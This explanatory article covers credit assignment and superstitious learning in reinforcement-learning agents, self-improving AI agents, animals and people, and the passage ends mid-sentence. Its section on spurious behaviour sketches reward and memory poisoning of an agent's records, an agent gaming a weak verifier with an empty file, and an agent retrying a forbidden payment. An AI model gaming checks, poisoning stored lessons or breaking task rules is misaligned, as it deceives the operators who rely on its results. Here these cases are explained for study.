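# How learning systems decide which past behaviors caused success, and how that judgment is manipulated

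## What it means for a past behavior to have caused success

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which of a learner's past actions deserve credit for an outcome. The term dates from the early 1960s, when computer scientists asked how a chess program could identify which of its moves had won a game. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) points out that feedback in most real tasks is noisy and late and contains little information about causes. This makes it hard to tell a lucky result from one caused by a good decision.

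Animals, people, and the newer AI agents that write notes to themselves after each task all face the same difficulty. They make attributions, or judgments that a particular past behavior produced an outcome, and later act on them. A learner with a wrong attribution may repeat a useless behavior for a long time because it keeps succeeding anyway.

### A nightly export job

Suppose a software agent runs a company's data export every night and may do something else first, such as clearing a cache (a store of temporary files). The export succeeds 80% of the time whatever the agent does first, but the agent doesn't have this information. It cleared the cache on 20 of 25 nights.

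| | Export succeeded | Export failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache cleared first | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Cache not cleared | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The agent began by clearing the cache on 16 of the 20 successful nights and four of the five failed ones. Its success rate was therefore 80% whether or not it cleared the cache. The difference between the success rates with and without a behavior, which psychologists call contingency and write ΔP, is zero here. A learner that looks for what its successes had in common will still rank clearing the cache near the top.

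In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy can be fixed ("always clear the cache first") or probabilistic ("clear it four nights in five"). In this example, an episode is one night's work, from the first action to the result. A verifier, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. Here it is a script that checks whether the complete file has arrived. The agent then receives a reward, a number scoring how well it did, say 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, often with later ones counting for less. For the export job, it is just that single 1 or 0.

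The advantage of an action is how much better it did, or is expected to do, than the agent's average in the same situation. With an average of 0.8, a successful night has an advantage of +0.2 and a failed one of −0.8.

### What each kind of learner stores

In current reinforcement learning systems, the policy is usually a neural network. After each batch of episodes, a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable. If clearing the cache gets undeserved credit, the only record of that error is a higher probability that the system will clear it again.

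The problem is worse for language models because their episodes are so long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-engineering setup in which an episode averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares several attempts at the same task and gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. On a successful night, clearing the cache would receive +0.2, the same as the command that started the export. The positive and negative advantages for a useless step cancel over many nights, since 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8, but they may not cancel over a short run of good nights.

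A self-improving agent stores text or code. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines the broader class as agents that modify their parameters, context, tools or architecture, based on their own runs or feedback, to do better later. It also requires that the change persist and alter the policy, so following an instruction once does not count. Many such agents leave the language model unchanged and modify their stored lessons, their skills, or the harness, which is the prompts, tools, filters and checks around the model that make it an agent.

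After a good night, such an agent might write the lesson "Clear the cache before starting the export" and read it before every later run. It might also turn the step into a script. *Metis* (2026) describes the two forms as complementary. Its system uses text as the low-commitment form and turns recurring plans into callable tools once they pass validation. Other agents go further and rewrite their own program. *MemCodex* (2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, which builds an archive of self-modifying coding agents and tests them on benchmarks.

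One episode usually changes a network's parameters only slightly, but a single run can be enough to produce a general rule in plain English. In the reflection systems that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys, the agent relies on its own judgment to save a lesson to lasting memory, and no separate step tests whether the lesson is true.

Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, describes superstitious behavior as persisting in an action that does not cause the consequence. The best-known case is B. F. Skinner's 1948 report of pigeons that acquired rituals while food arrived on a timer. People can also learn from each other what works. A folk belief is a causal belief that a community passes on and maintains through shared experience and testimony. Someone can hold one without ever having tried the behavior, as when a new engineer at a company hears "we always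 clear the cache first" and believes that it helps.

### The causal contrast

Whether clearing the cache caused a success is a question about what would have happened otherwise. The causal contrast makes this precise. Let $s$ be the situation just before the action, $a$ the action taken, $a'$ a stated reference action, $\pi$ the policy that the agent follows afterwards, and $G$ the return. Then

$$
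\text{causal contrast} = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s,\ \text{do } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[G \mid s,\ \text{do } a',\ \text{then follow } \pi]
$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything left to chance. For the export job, with "do nothing first" as the reference, the contrast is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

Zhang defines the same quantity for language-model agents and requires every part of it to be stated, including the verifier and how far ahead the return counts. Each part can change the answer. The prior situation has to match, because an agent that clears the cache only on quiet nights would otherwise attribute the effect of light traffic to the clearing. The later policy has to match because many actions help only if something else follows. In Pignatelli and colleagues' example, picking up a key has no value under a policy that never opens the door.

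The reference action matters most, though everyday talk of credit tends to leave it out. Suppose that in a different job, the export succeeds 80% of the time after clearing the cache, 80% after no preparation, 95% after a disk check and 40% after a database restart. The contrast for clearing the cache is 0 against no preparation, −0.15 against the disk check and +0.40 against the restart. All three figures are correct, so we can't say how much credit clearing the cache deserves without specifying the reference action.

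The statistician Holland (1986) wrote in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause", just as a medical trial measures a treatment against a control. The standard view in philosophy still treats causation as a relation between only a cause and an effect, but some philosophers add a contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* illustrates their view with a smoker named Paul. Paul's smoking a pack a day rather than nothing seems to be a cause of his lung cancer, but his smoking one pack rather than two does not.

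Reinforcement learning by default compares an action with what would normally have happened, meaning the average over the agent's own policy. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) propose this comparison in *Direct Advantage Estimation* because an agent often has more than two actions available. The result is exactly the expected advantage, which they therefore interpret as the causal effect of the action on the return. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) adopts this interpretation.

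Measuring an action against the agent's average behavior is convenient, but that average changes as the agent learns. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the agent can go up for a reward of 1 or down for 0, and neither choice affects anything later. The advantage of going up is 1 minus the probability that the agent goes up. It is 0.5 for an agent that picks at random and 0.1 for one that goes up nine times in ten, although going up earns the same reward in both cases. If going up is instead compared with going down, the difference is always 1. Partly for reasons like this, the field has no single measure of credit. Pignatelli and colleagues found that researchers agree on the informal idea but define it with a wide range of incompatible formulas.

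Another obstacle is that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same occasion. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Once the agent has cleared the cache on Tuesday, nobody can observe what would have happened that night if it hadn't. Any estimate of the contrast must rely on other nights and on assumptions about how similar they are to this one.

The contrast also leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by "cause". Suppose that one night clearing the cache freed the space the export needed, but an automatic cleanup would have freed it a minute later anyway. The clearing produced the success, yet its contrast against doing nothing is zero. Philosophers call this preemption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from such cases that a cause need not be necessary for its effect. The contrast is still more useful for a learner deciding what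 to do tomorrow, because dropping the step would do no harm as long as the cleanup works. Holland similarly recommended shifting attention from the causes of a given effect to the effects of a given cause.

### Spurious behavior

A spurious behavior is one that a learner credits with success and therefore keeps, even though its causal contrast is zero or negative. Clearing the cache has a contrast of zero relative to doing nothing, or a slightly negative one if the reward also counts the minutes it takes.

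A useless step can survive training if it makes no difference to the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small task in which the first action alone determines the outcome. Any policy that gets the first action right is optimal, whatever it does afterwards. An agent could therefore add an elaborate routine to the later steps and still earn the maximum reward, so training for reward would not discourage the routine.

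Such a habit usually starts by coincidence. Say the export fails one night, the agent clears the cache the next night, and the export succeeds. If the job succeeds 80% of the time anyway, four out of five remedies that do nothing will seem to have worked when tried after a failure. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), a study of self-improving agents whose test tasks include data exports, separates the quality of a decision from its outcome because chance can make a sound decision fail or an unsound one succeed, so a lesson drawn from the outcome alone can mislead later runs even without an adversary.

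Reinforcement learners pick up accidental regularities too. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used GRPO to train agents that could run Python code or search the web. When the training included cues related in meaning to search, the agents' rate of needless searches on math problems that called for code rose by up to 39.2%. In the reverse experiment, cues related to code had only a modest effect on factual questions, so agents do not always learn such regularities.

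Manipulation can also produce the false lesson. An attacker who wants the cache cleared every night, perhaps because it holds traces of an intrusion, could alter the recorded results so that nights without clearing count as failures. This is reward poisoning, which means altering the rewards a learner observes so that it adopts a behavior the attacker has chosen. The attacker could also insert a made-up experience or an instruction into the agent's notes, which is memory poisoning. The stored lesson might match, word for word, one that a coincidence produced, so reading it would not reveal where it came from. More nights of data tend to weaken a lesson based on coincidence, but an attacker who still has access can keep adding evidence for a planted one.

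Some unwanted behaviors resemble false attribution but need a different repair. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a clear case of actual false attribution. A task forbids paying for reservation changes with travel certificates, but the agent tries to do so anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent then wrongly blames the order of its steps and stores the advice to reorder them and retry the forbidden payment.

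An over-generalized attribution records a real effect but omits the condition it depends on. Suppose the cache did fill up on the last night of each month, and clearing it that night did help. A note reading "clear the cache before the export" leaves out that this applies only on that night. *The Memory Trap* (2026) formalizes this with an action that is right in one context, $c_0$, and harmful in all others. An agent that follows the full note never acts harmfully. If the note omits the condition, the rate of harmful actions rises to $P(x \neq c_0)$, the probability of being in any other context, or 29 nights in 30 for a 30-day month. An agent can also make this error by applying a correctly limited note outside its limits. Restoring the condition or making the agent respect it is better than deleting the note, which would discard a correct finding.

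An agent that exploits a faulty reward may still attribute the reward correctly. If the verifier checks only that a file with today's date exists, an agent that writes an empty file will earn a reward of 1 every night instead of 0.8 on average. The causal contrast on the reward is +0.2, but the company loses all its exports. A subtler exploit can arise when a model scores each step of a solution and training maximizes the expected sum of the scores. Zhang reports the argument behind a method called PURE: a learner can then collect points with safe-looking steps that contribute nothing to a correct answer. PURE instead values a solution by its worst remaining step. Better credit assignment would only help the agent find such exploits sooner, so the verifier or the scoring rule has to change.

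Reward poisoning resembles this last case, since the behavior does produce the altered reward while the tampering lasts. The behavior is still spurious in the sense defined above if the contrast uses the reward as the designer set it. By that measure, clearing the cache achieves nothing, however often it is credited in the doctored log.

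## Credit by closeness in time

The simplest rule for assigning credit is to give it to whatever came shortly before the reward. Psychologists call this closeness in time contiguity. A learner can follow the rule without a theory of how its world works or a record of what happens when it does something else. The rule is often right, because many causes act quickly. It fails when an irrelevant step falls between the cause and the reward, and when the reward would have come anyway.

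### Skinner's experiment

Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* described how hungry pigeons behave on a response-independent schedule, in which food arrives regardless of what they do. Each bird was at 75% of its well-fed weight and spent a few minutes a day in a cage. A clock moved a food hopper within reach at fixed intervals, typically every 15 seconds, and held it there for five seconds.

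Six of the eight birds developed a ritual so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly on how often it occurred. One bird turned counterclockwise, making two or three turns between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. The sixth made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it.

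Skinner explained the rituals by accidental reinforcement. The bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the hopper appeared. If the next meal comes soon enough, the bird will probably be doing the same thing again, which strengthens the behavior further. On this account, long intervals work less well partly because the bird performs the behavior many times without being fed, which weakens it. Skinner found a 15-second interval very effective and a one-minute interval much less so.

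An established ritual could last a long time. One bird, fed every minute, came to hop from its right foot to its left. After Skinner turned the clock off, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hop returned when feeding resumed. After a second extinction, though, the bird began walking around the cage instead, and the hop never came back.

Skinner compared the pigeons' behavior to the rituals people use to change their luck at cards. He also noted that feeding pigeons every 15 seconds in effect rewards whatever they often do 15 seconds after eating, so the rewarded behavior is not selected at random from everything a bird can do. Later critics built on this qualification.

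### Later pigeon experiments

Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* that the 1948 paper's only quantitative record was of the hopping bird. In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure with an observer who logged 16 kinds of behavior second by second. Four pigeons received free food for dozens of daily sessions, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals averaging eight seconds.

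The birds' behavior settled into two classes. Soon after eating, they circled, flapped or pecked at the floor, and these interim activities differed from bird to bird. Later in the interval, they began a terminal response, which usually continued until the food arrived. In nearly every case, this response was pecking at the wall around the feeder.

How the pecking developed is the strongest evidence against Skinner's explanation. In the early sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the feeder opening, and this behavior coincided with food most often. By the contiguity rule it should have grown stronger, but it disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it. For seven sessions, according to Steele, one bird spent over 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the opening, and in the eighth it switched to pecking.

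Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that regular feeding drew out behavior pigeons already have for dealing with food. This resembles Pavlov's conditioning, in which a signal for food comes to trigger part of the animal's response to food. Here the signal was the time since the last meal. They did not think this explained every case, since one bird's terminal response, until its schedule changed, was to keep its head in the feeder.

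*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) used Skinner's 15-second interval and found almost no individual differences. All four birds in the first experiment circled away from the hopper after eating, then moved back and forth along its wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. This pattern appeared within the first two sessions, leaving little time for accidental rewards to shape each bird separately. None of the four pecked the wall, which also counts against a simple Pavlovian account. When the hopper was in the middle of a large chamber's floor, the birds circled it instead, much as pigeons do when foraging on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas therefore explained the rituals as parts of the species' normal search for food.

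Comparisons between species support them. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe work in which ring-necked doves on free-food schedules behaved much like pigeons, while chickens did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild relatives do when they forage.

Skinner stood by his original observation. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he was sure of it and had often repeated it in lectures, and that each bird's ritual was "of unpredictable topography", where "topography" means the form of the movement. The two sets of observations may differ less than they seem to. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that Skinner had sometimes recorded interim activities, which are more varied and, early in training, more striking. Timberlake and Lucas also saw most of Skinner's rituals, but as parts of one pattern that all their birds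 shared. An observer who picked out the most noticeable movement in each bird could have recorded a different ritual for each.

### What survives of Skinner's account

Behavior that once earned food can persist after food becomes free, but not just before food arrives, where the contiguity rule would put it. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, tracked the heads of three pigeons by camera. The birds first received free food every 15 seconds and paced near the feeder. The researchers then made food depend on raising the head into an invisible three-centimeter sphere near the back of the chamber. When free food returned, the birds moved toward the sphere just after eating, when the next reward was still far off, and went back to the feeder wall before the next meal.

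Pigeons can also tell, to a degree, whether they caused something. In a 1978 experiment by Peter Killeen, a lit key sometimes went dark because the bird had pecked it and sometimes on its own. The bird then pecked one of two side keys to report which had happened, and was right on 80–90% of trials. Birds were more likely to report that they had caused the change when it came sooner after their last peck, and when that answer earned a larger reward. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe repeated the test with six pigeons in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023). The birds were most accurate when the event was a light going off and least accurate when it was food. These results suggest that pigeons use closeness in time as one clue to whether they caused an event, and that some superstitious behavior may reflect what the bird stands to gain by acting as if it were in control.

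Accidental reinforcement plays a similarly modest role in studies of people. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment by Koichi Ono in which 20 students could pull three levers while a timer delivered reward points. Only three developed consistent superstitious behavior. In a later study of nine students, three temporarily responded more when rewards were free, but the effect did not recur when the researchers repeated the condition.

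Therapists often treat harmful behavior by providing attention, food or breaks on a timer. If accidental reinforcement were powerful, some of these deliveries would strengthen the behavior they are meant to reduce. But a meta-analysis that Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite found a large reduction in the behavior, and reports of accidental strengthening are rare.

*Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans* (Catania and Cutts, 1963) provides the best evidence for contiguity in adults. Pressing one button produced rewards at irregular times, on average every 30 seconds, while pressing a second button never did. Most people pressed both. They stopped pressing the second button when the researchers added a delay between switching buttons and the next possible reward, so that a press on the second button could no longer come just before a reward. Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that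 the new procedure might have changed behavior in some other way, but the result is what the contiguity rule predicts.

Young children make a related error about signals. *Measuring preschoolers’ superstitious tendencies* (2012) had children aged three to five tap a computer to make a picture appear. On half the trials, an irrelevant stimulus came on at a random time before the picture, and the children did more of their tapping while it was present.

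Some human superstitions form without a rewarding event. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study in which people tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen, although nothing they did affected it. Those who saw the word rarely or never were more confident that they had found a method than those who saw it often. No reward followed any particular act, but they seem to have credited their efforts for the long stretches without the word. Adults can also invent a rule from one or two coincidences and then follow it, which makes it hard to tell whether rewards or the invented rule produced the behavior.

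### Eligibility traces

Many reinforcement learning programs use a numerical form of the contiguity rule. Miller, Freeman and colleagues note in *Structured Credit Assignment in Mice* (2023) that artificial agents typically credit all the states and actions that recently preceded a reward. The usual method is to give each action an eligibility trace, a number that records how recently the agent took it. The trace is set to 1 when the agent acts and is multiplied by a fixed factor below 1 at every later step. With a factor of 0.9, an action taken $k$ steps before the reward has a trace of $0.9^k$.

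Suppose an export succeeds if the agent has run a disk check and fails otherwise. The agent runs the check five steps before the result and clears the cache, which does nothing, one step before. Clearing the cache has a trace of 0.90, while the disk check, which caused the success, has a trace of $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

When the result comes in, the learner first adds up the credit it has already stored for the actions it took, which gives its prediction $\hat{R}$ of the reward. It subtracts this from the actual reward $R$ to get a prediction error. It then adjusts the stored credit $w_i$ of each action in proportion to that action's trace $e_i$:

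$$
w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(R - \hat{R})\,e_i
$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no stored credit at the start, three nights might go as follows.

| Night | Disk check | Cache cleared | Reward | Credit for the check | Credit for clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.059 | 0.090 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 0 | 0.059 | 0.082 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 1 | 0.115 | 0.082 |

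After one night, the learner gives more credit to clearing, the useless step, than to the check. Two nights on which the agent takes only one of the two actions are enough to reverse the order. If the agent keeps varying the two independently, the credit for the check approaches 1 and the credit for clearing approaches 0. The traces affect how fast the credits approach these values, but not the values themselves.

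Repetition alone does not help. If the agent always does both, the prediction error reaches zero when the two credits add up to 1, and learning stops. By then the credits have grown in proportion to their traces, so the credit stays at 0.60 for clearing the cache and 0.40 for the disk check, however many more nights follow. Similarly, Skinner's birds had few intervals without their rituals to learn from, because they typically performed them five or six times in 15 seconds.

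The correction also depends on subtracting a prediction. A learner that only added up the traces after every success would rank clearing the cache above the disk check if it cleared the cache on more than about two-thirds of successful nights. Comparing success rates with and without a behavior (ΔP), or estimating what would have happened without it, separates the two behaviors more directly.

Traces also give little credit to distant causes. With a decay factor of 0.9, an action 64 steps back has a trace of roughly 0.001, and 64 is about the average number of turns in the software-engineering episodes that Zhang cites. A factor closer to 1 gives distant actions more credit but distinguishes less between steps. At exactly 1, every earlier action has the same weight, as every token of an attempt does in GRPO.

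Temporal-difference learning handles delay by correcting predictions at every step instead of waiting for the end. The learner keeps a value $V(s)$ for each situation $s$, which is the return it expects from there on. After each step, it computes

$$
\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)
$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, discounts later rewards. A positive $\delta$ means that things now look better than they did one step ago, and the learner raises $V(s)$ accordingly. Starting from values of zero and without traces, only the situation just before the reward gains value on the first success. On the second success, the situation before that one gains too, so a cause five steps back gets its first credit on the fifth success. Traces speed this up by letting each error reach several earlier steps at once.

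This method can protect against a misleading last step. If the agent's description of its situation records that the disk check is done, the value of that situation climbs toward 1, and clearing the cache afterwards doesn't raise it further. If the description omits the check, the agent can't tell nights with the check from nights without it and has to average over both. Its estimates are then noisier, and a run of coincidences does more damage.

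### Animals that use more than recency

Miller and colleagues built an experiment to separate the effect of recency from the effect of knowing which outcomes an action controls. Twelve mice turned a wheel left or right, and then two spouts could each deliver a sweet drink, one cherry and the other grape. Each mouse could control one of the flavors. Turning the wheel in one direction made that flavor likely and turning it in the other made it unlikely, and the two directions swapped at unpredictable times. The other flavor was a distractor that arrived with the same probability whatever the mouse did.

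A learner that uses only recency would repeat any choice that either drink followed, while one that knows the structure of the task would ignore the distractor. Over 198 sessions, the mice's behavior fell between the two. The controllable drink affected their next choices more, but they were also more likely to repeat a choice after the distractor alone than after no drink. Knowledge of the task thus reduced the error without removing it, even though the two drinks tasted different and came from different spouts.

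Animals capable of more complex learning can also develop more complex superstitions. Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, showed monkeys pairs of pictures and rewarded their choices at random. The monkeys came to choose as if the pictures had a fixed order, although none existed. Unlike a pigeon's hop, which is a single repeated movement, this error extends to comparisons between pictures. A consistent ranking does not prove abstract reasoning, however, because a picture that happened to earn more rewards early on could also rise in the ranking through simple reinforcement.

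### Predicting forward or looking back

Temporal-difference learning works forward, starting from a situation or an action and estimating how much reward will follow. An animal could instead work backward from the reward to what tended to come before it. To do this properly, it would have to compare how often a candidate cause preceded rewards with how often it occurred in general. In the original export job, the agent cleared the cache before 80% of its successes, but it also cleared the cache on 80% of all nights, so the backward comparison gives zero, as the forward one does.

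A learner that knows how common the cause and the reward are can convert either direction into the other. Looking back is practical when rewards are rare, because the learner only needs to search for causes after a reward occurs.

The dispute over which method animals use centers on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that is important for learning. The leading account since the 1990s is that brief changes in dopamine signal the prediction error $\delta$. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that dopamine instead reflects a backward search for causes. In one test, they gave mice rewards at random times. The dopamine response to these rewards grew with experience, which their model predicted and the standard prediction-error account did not.

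Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice to expect a reward after a cue and then added extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less at the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second cue preceded the extra rewards, licking and dopamine responses to the original cue didn't change. The original cue preceded a smaller share of all rewards in both conditions, so the backward model had trouble explaining the difference. A temporal-difference model could explain the difference with a suitable representation of the waiting time between trials.

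Other results favor looking back. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr and colleagues (2024) gave rats extra deliveries of one of two rewards. Dopamine responses to the cue paired with that reward weakened, and a backward causal model fitted the pattern better than a standard reinforcement learning model did. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke and colleagues (2026) found that mice learned more from each pairing of cue and reward when the rewards were further apart. Removing as many as 19 of every 20 pairings over a fixed period made no difference to overall learning. A simple forward learner that makes the same-sized correction at every pairing would have learned much less from the remaining pairings.

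None of these experiments rules out forward prediction as a whole, because a temporal-difference model's predictions depend on how it divides up the time between trials and how fast it learns. The mice and rats were also mostly learning which cues precede rewards, so it remains unclear whether they assign credit to their own actions in the same way.

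## Credit by comparing success with and without the behavior

A learner can compare how often it succeeds with a behavior and how often it succeeds without it, ignoring timing. This takes more memory than the contiguity rule, because the learner must also remember the occasions when it did not act, but it can then recognize a reward that would have come anyway.

### The four cells

Psychologists label the four cells of a table like the export job's $a$ to $d$. The agent cleared the cache on $a$ = 16 successful nights and $b$ = 4 failed ones, and left it alone on $c$ = 4 successful nights and $d$ = 1 failed one. In these letters, the contingency is

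$$
\Delta P = \frac{a}{a+b} - \frac{c}{c+d} = \frac{16}{20} - \frac{4}{5} = 0
$$

The 16 nights in cell $a$ are not enough to show that clearing the cache helps, because we would expect the same number if clearing did nothing. If an agent clears the cache on 80% of nights and the job succeeds 80% of the time, chance alone gives an expected 0.8 × 0.8 × 25 = 16 such nights.

ΔP equals the causal effect of clearing only if the nights with and without clearing are otherwise alike. Even then, people often misjudge the relationship shown in the table.

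### The medicine experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one task. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2019) uses a standard version of it. Participants imagine that they are specialists in a fictitious disease and must find out whether an experimental drug ends its crises. For each patient in turn, they learn whether the patient took the drug, predict whether the patient will recover, and then see the result. At the end, they rate the drug from 0 (not effective at all) to 100 (totally effective).

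Of every 48 patients, 36 took the drug, and 27 of them recovered. Of the 12 who did not take it, nine recovered. The recovery rate is 75% with or without the drug, so ΔP is zero. Psychologists call the judgment that such a drug works a causal illusion. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2024) describes a study by Torres and colleagues that used the same frequencies. Only 3% of participants in that study gave a rating of zero, and 87% gave 50 or more.

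The illusion grows when the outcome or the candidate cause is common. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* (Shankar, Byrom and colleagues, 2024) varied the two frequencies separately. In the first experiment, 85 people each judged four fictitious drugs after seeing 40 patients per drug, and ΔP was zero for every drug.

| Patients who took the drug | Patients who recovered | Mean rating |
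|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 18.6 |
| 50% | 80% | 43.7 |
| 20% | 50% | 31.3 |
| 80% | 50% | 43.5 |

Frequent recovery raised the mean rating by 25 points, and frequent treatment by 12. The effect of frequent treatment was also less reliable, and was not statistically significant among people who had judged the drugs with rare and frequent recovery a few days earlier. In two further experiments, showing the recovery before the treatment made little difference. People seem to respond to which event is the possible cause, regardless of which they see first.

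*Two base rates, two weights* (2026) interprets the effect of frequent causes as a form of base-rate neglect, in which people do not correct enough for how common the cause is. With some real remedies, both the cause (taking the remedy) and the outcome (recovery) are common. *Bridging the divide* (Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey, 2019) notes that Americans mostly use homeopathic medicines for mild complaints such as colds, which usually clear up anyway, and that people may use a remedy more freely if it has no side effects.

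### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

A learner can approach ΔP without counting cells, by correcting a prediction after every trial. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known rule of this kind in 1972 to explain Pavlovian conditioning. Each cue has a strength $V$, and after every trial the strength of each cue that was present changes by

$$
\Delta V = \alpha\beta\,(\lambda - \textstyle\sum V)
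$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. The learner's prediction is $\sum V$, the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The learning rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. The rule resembles the update with eligibility traces, except that every cue present has a trace of 1.

The rule also needs a background cue, representing everything that stays the same across trials. Without it, the learner would have only the behavior to credit for successes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the combined learning rate $\alpha\beta$ is 0.2 for clearing the cache and 0.1 for the background, which is less noticeable. Five nights might then go as follows.

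| Night | Cache cleared | Export | Prediction | Error | Credit for clearing | Credit for background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Succeeded | 0.00 | +1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Yes | Succeeded | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 3 | No | Succeeded | 0.17 | +0.83 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Yes | Failed | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 5 | Yes | Succeeded | 0.42 | +0.58 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The export succeeded on three of the four nights with clearing and on the only night without it, so ΔP for these five nights is −0.25. Clearing still ends up with more credit than the background. Early successes are unexpected, and the learner divides the credit for each one among whatever was present. Clearing therefore gains more early credit when success is frequent and when clearing is frequent.

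The mistaken credit for clearing mostly disappears with more nights. Once the two credits add up to about 0.8, nights with clearing no longer produce a prediction error on average. But on nights without clearing, the background alone predicts too little, so its credit keeps growing. The two credits together then predict too much on nights with clearing, so the credit for clearing falls. Averaged over many random sequences with these rates, the credit for clearing peaks at about 0.45 around the eleventh night, then falls to 0.39 after 25 nights, 0.15 after 100 and 0.04 after 200.

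The rule thus predicts that people will develop an illusion early and lose it with experience.

### Illusions that do not fade

Barberia and colleagues tested this prediction with 150 psychology students. Half rated the drug after 48 patients and half after 288. With the learning rates from the researchers' simulations, the drug's credit should fall from about 0.2 to nearly zero between those two points. But the students who saw 288 patients gave a mean rating of 55.3, about the same as those who saw 48. The data gave moderate evidence that the extra patients made no difference.

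These students had learned a good deal about untreated patients. During the last 48 trials, they predicted recovery for 73% of untreated patients, close to the true 75%, and for 86% of treated ones. But when asked to imagine 100 new untreated patients, they expected only 58 to recover.

One explanation is that people compare the two recovery rates but give more weight to the rate with the drug. If both rates were 0.75 and the rate without the drug counted half as much, the comparison would give 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 instead of zero. Seeing more patients would not change that result, so the illusion that the drug works would not fade.

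Asking people to judge the drug repeatedly did seem to help. The students who first answered after 48 patients then saw the remaining 240, answering again after every 48. Their final mean rating was 43.8. The researchers suggest that the repeated questions about recovery with and without the drug drew the students' attention to the comparison.

García-Arch and colleagues reanalyzed these students' answers and found two patterns within the average. About 59% of the students kept a stable illusion, while the ratings of the rest declined. The stable group made up 71% of a second sample and 77% of a third, which was representative of the UK population. Their clustering method always divides people into at least two groups, so the split may be a matter of degree. Still, in all three samples, more evidence of zero contingency did not weaken most people's belief.

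### Causal power

ΔP treats a rise in the success rate from 0% to 10% as equal to a rise from 80% to 90%. In 1997, the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed a measure called causal power that distinguishes them. It assumes that a success can come from the background or from the behavior, and that the two work independently. Let $q$ be the success rate without the behavior and $w$ the probability that the behavior produces a success by itself. The success rate with the behavior is then $q + (1-q)w$, and solving for $w$ gives

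$$
w = \frac{\Delta P}{1 - q}
$$

Causal power is the share of would-be failures that the behavior turns into successes. A behavior that raises the success rate from 80% to 90% prevents half of the failures, so its power is 0.5, while one that raises it from 0% to 10% has a power of only 0.1. If every run succeeds without the behavior, there are no failures to prevent and the power is undefined. For a behavior that lowers the success rate, Cheng's formula instead divides the drop by $q$, the success rate without the behavior.

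The cognitive scientists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum later showed that the choice between the two measures depends on how one thinks causes combine. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) explains that causal power is a cause's strength in a model like Cheng's, while ΔP is its strength in a model where effects add up.

Neither measure reflects the amount of evidence. For the export job, both are zero after 25 nights and would be zero after 2,500 nights with the same success rates. With little data, both can change a lot by chance. If one more of the 20 nights with clearing had succeeded, ΔP would have been 0.05 and causal power 0.25.

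### When a coincidence is good evidence

Griffiths and Tenenbaum separate the question of how strong a cause is from the question of whether it is a cause at all. To answer the second, an ideal learner asks how probable the observations would be if there were a causal link and how probable they would be if there were none. It then multiplies its prior odds, which reflect how plausible the link seemed beforehand, by the ratio of the two:

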